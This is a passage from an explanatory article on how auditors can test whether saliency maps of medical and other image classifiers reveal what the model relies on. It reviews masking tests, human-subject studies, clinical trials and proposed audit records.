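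The shoulder cell's weight is about 400 times larger than the hot cell's. Even if the marker is close enough to the hot cell's centre for distance to favour that cell five to one, the marker gets a value of only 0.11. The lesion gets nearly 1.0, so the overlay shows a neatly outlined red lesion next to a cold marker.

The auditor can separate the two objects by masking. This means covering the lesion with nearby lung texture and running the model, then restoring the lesion and doing the same with the marker. Two models with identical coarse maps could give these class scores:

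| X-ray | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Lesion hidden | 0.6 | 3.8 |
| Marker hidden | 3.9 | 0.7 |
| Both hidden | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Model A relies on the lesion and model B on the marker, but their refined maps are the same because the coarse map and the guide are the same. An auditor checking model B sees an outlined lesion and approves a model that may fail at any hospital with different markers.

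The opposite error is just as easy to produce. If the marker lay at the centre of the hot cell, the same software would outline the marker and leave the lesion cold. An auditor who trusted that map would reject model A even though it works properly.

Hiding both objects together detects a model that can use either one. As a control, the auditor should also hide a same-sized patch of ordinary tissue and repeat the test with a different fill.

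### Planted faults and human testers

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs, the breeds the model predicted and attribution maps. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some of the models had planted faults. The median ratings were:

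| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Most testers of the background model noticed that the maps did not highlight what they expected, but some recommended it anyway. Testers rejected the model with wrong labels more firmly, mainly because they could see it named the wrong breeds. This limits the study, because someone who can already recognise a wrong answer has little need for a map.

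A second study added a group that saw no explanations. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, recruited 200 people and warned only some of them that a model might rely on an irrelevant cue. These are the median ratings for the faulty models:

| Explanation | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
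| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

SmoothGrad maps made people a little more cautious about the faulty model, but their median rating of 3 was not a rejection. Only the people who had both TCAV and a warning rejected it. TCAV measures how sensitive a model is to a concept the user names, so the user has to suspect the cue before testing for it.

The researchers also measured false alarms. They added a hospital tag to hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, and trained a model to estimate age group. To check whether the model relied on the tag, they added it to X-rays the model had placed in other age groups and counted how often the prediction switched to "pre-puberty". They called a model faulty if the prediction switched more than 85% of the time and normal if it switched less than 10%. They ran a similar test with dog photographs. The table gives the similarity (SSIM)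 between the attribution maps and an ideal map that marks only the tag.

| Images and method | Model relies on the tag | Model ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Hands, gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Hands, guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Dogs, gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Dogs, guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

An ideal map is mostly blank, which probably raises all of these scores. But the comparison between the columns is still worrying, because on the dog photographs the gradient maps matched the tag slightly better when the model didn't use it. Guided backpropagation was best at marking a tag the model used, but it also marked unused tags most strongly, as we would expect from a method that redraws sharp edges. When the cue was a blurred background instead of a tag, every method did poorly.

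*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may detect unknown cues. It proposes a score for comparing how well different types of explanation detect them.

The best evidence that attribution maps help people understand a model comes from a fault that covers a large area of the image. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested 1,150 people on three tasks. In each of three sessions, participants studied five images with the model's predictions and attribution maps, then predicted its output for seven new images without maps. One model told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. By the last session, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps predicted its output correctly 84.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% for people who had seen no maps. A third group saw maps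 of what stands out in a photograph, computed without the model, and scored 61.4%. So the improvement came from information about the model, not merely from having a heatmap to look at.

On a second task, classifying leaves, some maps helped, but less. On the third, where a standard classifier often confused two kinds of fox, none helped. Colin and colleagues suggest that maps show where to look but not what the model responds to there. If a map highlights the ears of both foxes, the user still doesn't know whether the model uses the ears' shape, their colour or something else. Deletion scores did not predict which maps would help people.

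### Trials with experts

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports two randomised experiments. In the first, 48 workers at a Siemens factory inspected 200 images of circuit boards. In the second, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. All participants saw the AI's score, and a randomly chosen half also saw a heatmap.

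| Result | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Workers: balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Workers: wrong AI outputs overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Radiologists: balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Radiologists: wrong AI outputs overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Heatmaps improved accuracy in both experiments, but the second and fourth rows, which cover the AI's wrong outputs, matter more to an auditor. With heatmaps, factory workers caught more of the AI's mistakes, while radiologists caught slightly fewer. The radiologists' accuracy improved because they accepted more of the AI's correct outputs. Both rows are uncertain because the AI's published accuracy figures imply only five wrong outputs in each experiment. The factory heatmaps also marked differences from a faultless product, so they could have helped workers find a defect without revealing anything about why a classifier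 had made its decision.

Jabbour and colleagues tested a deliberately biased AI in a trial where clinicians diagnosed nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* reports that standard predictions with explanations raised accuracy by 4.4%, while biased predictions lowered it by 11.3%, and that explanations did not reduce this harm. The fault was visible in the explanations, which highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. So even a map that correctly reveals a fault may not lead a busy clinician to act on it.

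Newer evidence is mixed and often weak. A systematic review from May 2026, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) at low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding SmoothGrad maps raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant.

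*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (February 2026) reports a rise from 96.7% to 99.9% when three radiologists used Grad-CAM. But the radiologists read each scan first without the map and then with it, so the second look could explain some of the gain. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* also supports marking the relevant area, but the experiment gave only correct advice, so it could not test whether people notice faults.

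Radiologists' complaints about maps can also encourage developers to refine them. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists reviewed maps for a muscle disease and criticised them as "very broad and generic". Five said they fully distrusted the model. A guide image would make such maps look more precise and might restore some trust, whether or not the model was reliable.

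### Maps at a new hospital

Some developers hope software can use maps to flag individual mistakes without a human reader. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two classifiers on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested them on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the models reported were wrong, so there were plenty of errors to detect.

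For each finding, they divided the share of the map's colour that fell on the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupied. If the chest fills 60% of the image and gets 93% of the colour, the result is 1.55. They then measured how well this number separated correct findings from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These are the results for the convolutional network with Grad-CAM:

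| Site | Attribution on the chest | Model's own confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

Adding the map to an error detector based on confidence didn't help at any site, and the data rule out a gain of more than 0.011. In Hanoi, adding the map made the convolutional network's detector worse. Maps concentrated on the chest were associated with slightly more errors at the NIH but fewer in Hanoi, so a rule learned at the NIH was backwards in Hanoi.

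These maps had passed a randomisation test, with a correlation of only 0.03 after the researchers randomised the last layer. The maps therefore depended on what the network had learned, but those for wrong findings looked as sensible as those for correct ones. Chapagai and colleagues explain that a confident false positive also comes from strong evidence, which is usually somewhere in the chest. The maps also located findings poorly. At best, their hottest point fell inside the radiologists' outline for 57.5% of findings, compared with 88.8% for other radiologists.

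Checking whether the colour is on the chest is a crude measure that would miss a marker overlapping the lung. The study also didn't test whether radiologists could use the maps to find errors.

Pooling many maps may work better than inspecting them one at a time. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) combines maps across a whole dataset and ranks image regions by their attribution. On face photographs, chest X-rays and brain scans, it used these rankings to detect reliance on features linked to sex, including some that people can't see. Weakening the suspect regions improved accuracy for the group on which the model did worst. This improvement is more convincing evidence than the rankings, because it comes from changing the input and measuring what the model does.

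### Four claims and the evidence for them

In the X-ray example, the auditor might want to make any of the four claims in the table's columns. The first three are about the lesion.

| Evidence | Rough location | Exact border | Use of shape | Marker not used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse map | Partly | No | No | No |
| Image-guided map | No more than the coarse map | No | No | No |
| Masking an object | Yes | No | No | For this image only |
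| Masking thin strips | Yes | Roughly | No | No |
| Redrawing the outline | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Adding and removing the marker in many images | No | No | No | Up to a measured rate |

A coarse map can support the claim that the score depended on something in or near a cell, especially if the map changes when the model's weights are randomized. A change in the score after masking that cell is better evidence.

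To test whether the model relies on the exact border shown in a map, an auditor can hide a strip five pixels wide just inside the lesion's outline, then one just outside it. If both strips change the score by the same amount, the model's evidence extends past the outline, even if the map stops sharply there. The result is only approximate, because the model may also respond to the edges of the strip.

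To show that a model used shape, the auditor has to change the outline and keep everything else as similar as possible, for example by replacing a lesion's spiky edge with a smooth one of the same area and brightness. A marked location isn't enough. In *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool*, radiologists described the areas that an AI had marked as important on lung scans, and agreed on the main label for only 12% of them. If experts can't agree on what a marked area contains, the mark can't establish which feature the model used. Image-editing models such as *RoentMod* (2025), which modifies chest X-rays to find shortcuts, can help make these changes, but the auditor still needs to check that nothing else in the X-ray changed.

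The hardest claim to support is that the model did not use a marker, and a map that leaves the marker blank is very weak evidence for it. If the model has learned that a certain marker comes from a clinic with mostly healthy patients, the marker lowers the score, but Grad-CAM leaves it blank because it drops negative values. Masking the marker would reveal its effect, because the score would rise.

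The auditor should therefore add the marker to many X-rays that lack it, remove it from many that have it, and record every change in score. Suppose the auditor adds the marker to 300 randomly chosen X-rays and the model's decision never changes. The true rate of changes could still be as high as

$$1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 1\%$$

at the usual 95% confidence level. Adebayo and colleagues accepted a model as normal if a planted cue changed fewer than 10% of its predictions. That was reasonable for their experiment, but it could be far too lenient for a hospital. The result also applies only to the tested marker. It provides no evidence about a cue that nobody thought to add or remove.

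### What the audit file should hold

An audit file should let someone else separate the model's contribution to a map from that of the software. This requires at least four records:

- **The unrefined map.** The file should keep the 49 numbers from before any rescaling, not just a picture, along with the class, the layer and the model version.
- **The upsampling method and guide.** For the X-ray, this means joint bilateral upsampling, its two $\sigma$ settings and the X-ray itself as the guide. If a learned upsampler or a segmentation model drew the borders, its version belongs in the file too.
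- **A random-weight control.** The whole pipeline should run again on a randomised model. For a refined map, the file should also include the guide swap described earlier.
- **An intervention on the input.** The file should contain the altered X-rays, the fill and the scores before and after each change, including changes that had no effect.

Sarpong and Commey's ten-item checklist from July 2026 overlaps with this list, but its purpose is to help other researchers reproduce an attribution and judge whether it suits the question. Sarpong and Commey present it as a proposal, not a ratified standard.

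| Audit record | Closest item in the checklist |
|---|---|
| Unrefined map | The model and the exact output being explained, but not the map before refinement |
| Upsampling method and guide | Display changes such as smoothing and clipping, but neither upsampling nor a guide image by name |
| Random-weight control | At least one randomisation test, of either the weights or the training data |
| Intervention on the input | At least one faithfulness score and one stability score, but no test of a particular suspect cue |

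A study could therefore complete all ten items and still publish a map whose borders came from the photograph. Sarpong and Commey's completed example checklist for an image classifier describes the features only as "pixel-level attribution" and gives no display settings. Including the name of the upsampling method and the guide it used in that item would fix much of this problem.

An audit file should also include any applicable checklist items that the four records leave out, such as the baseline for integrated gradients, the random seeds and number of samples for randomized methods, and the known failures of the chosen method.

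### Rules about explanations

Chapagai and colleagues note that international consensus guidance on trustworthy AI in health care lists explainability among its six guiding principles. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, a news report on the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, says that recent regulatory guidance had called for AI models to include explanations to help reduce errors, but that the researchers saw little data on whether this works.

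Both descriptions cover whether a model comes with an explanation, but not how the software produces it. An auditor who has to apply such a rule should check whether its wording also covers the method. The refined X-ray map of model B would satisfy a rule that requires only an explanation.
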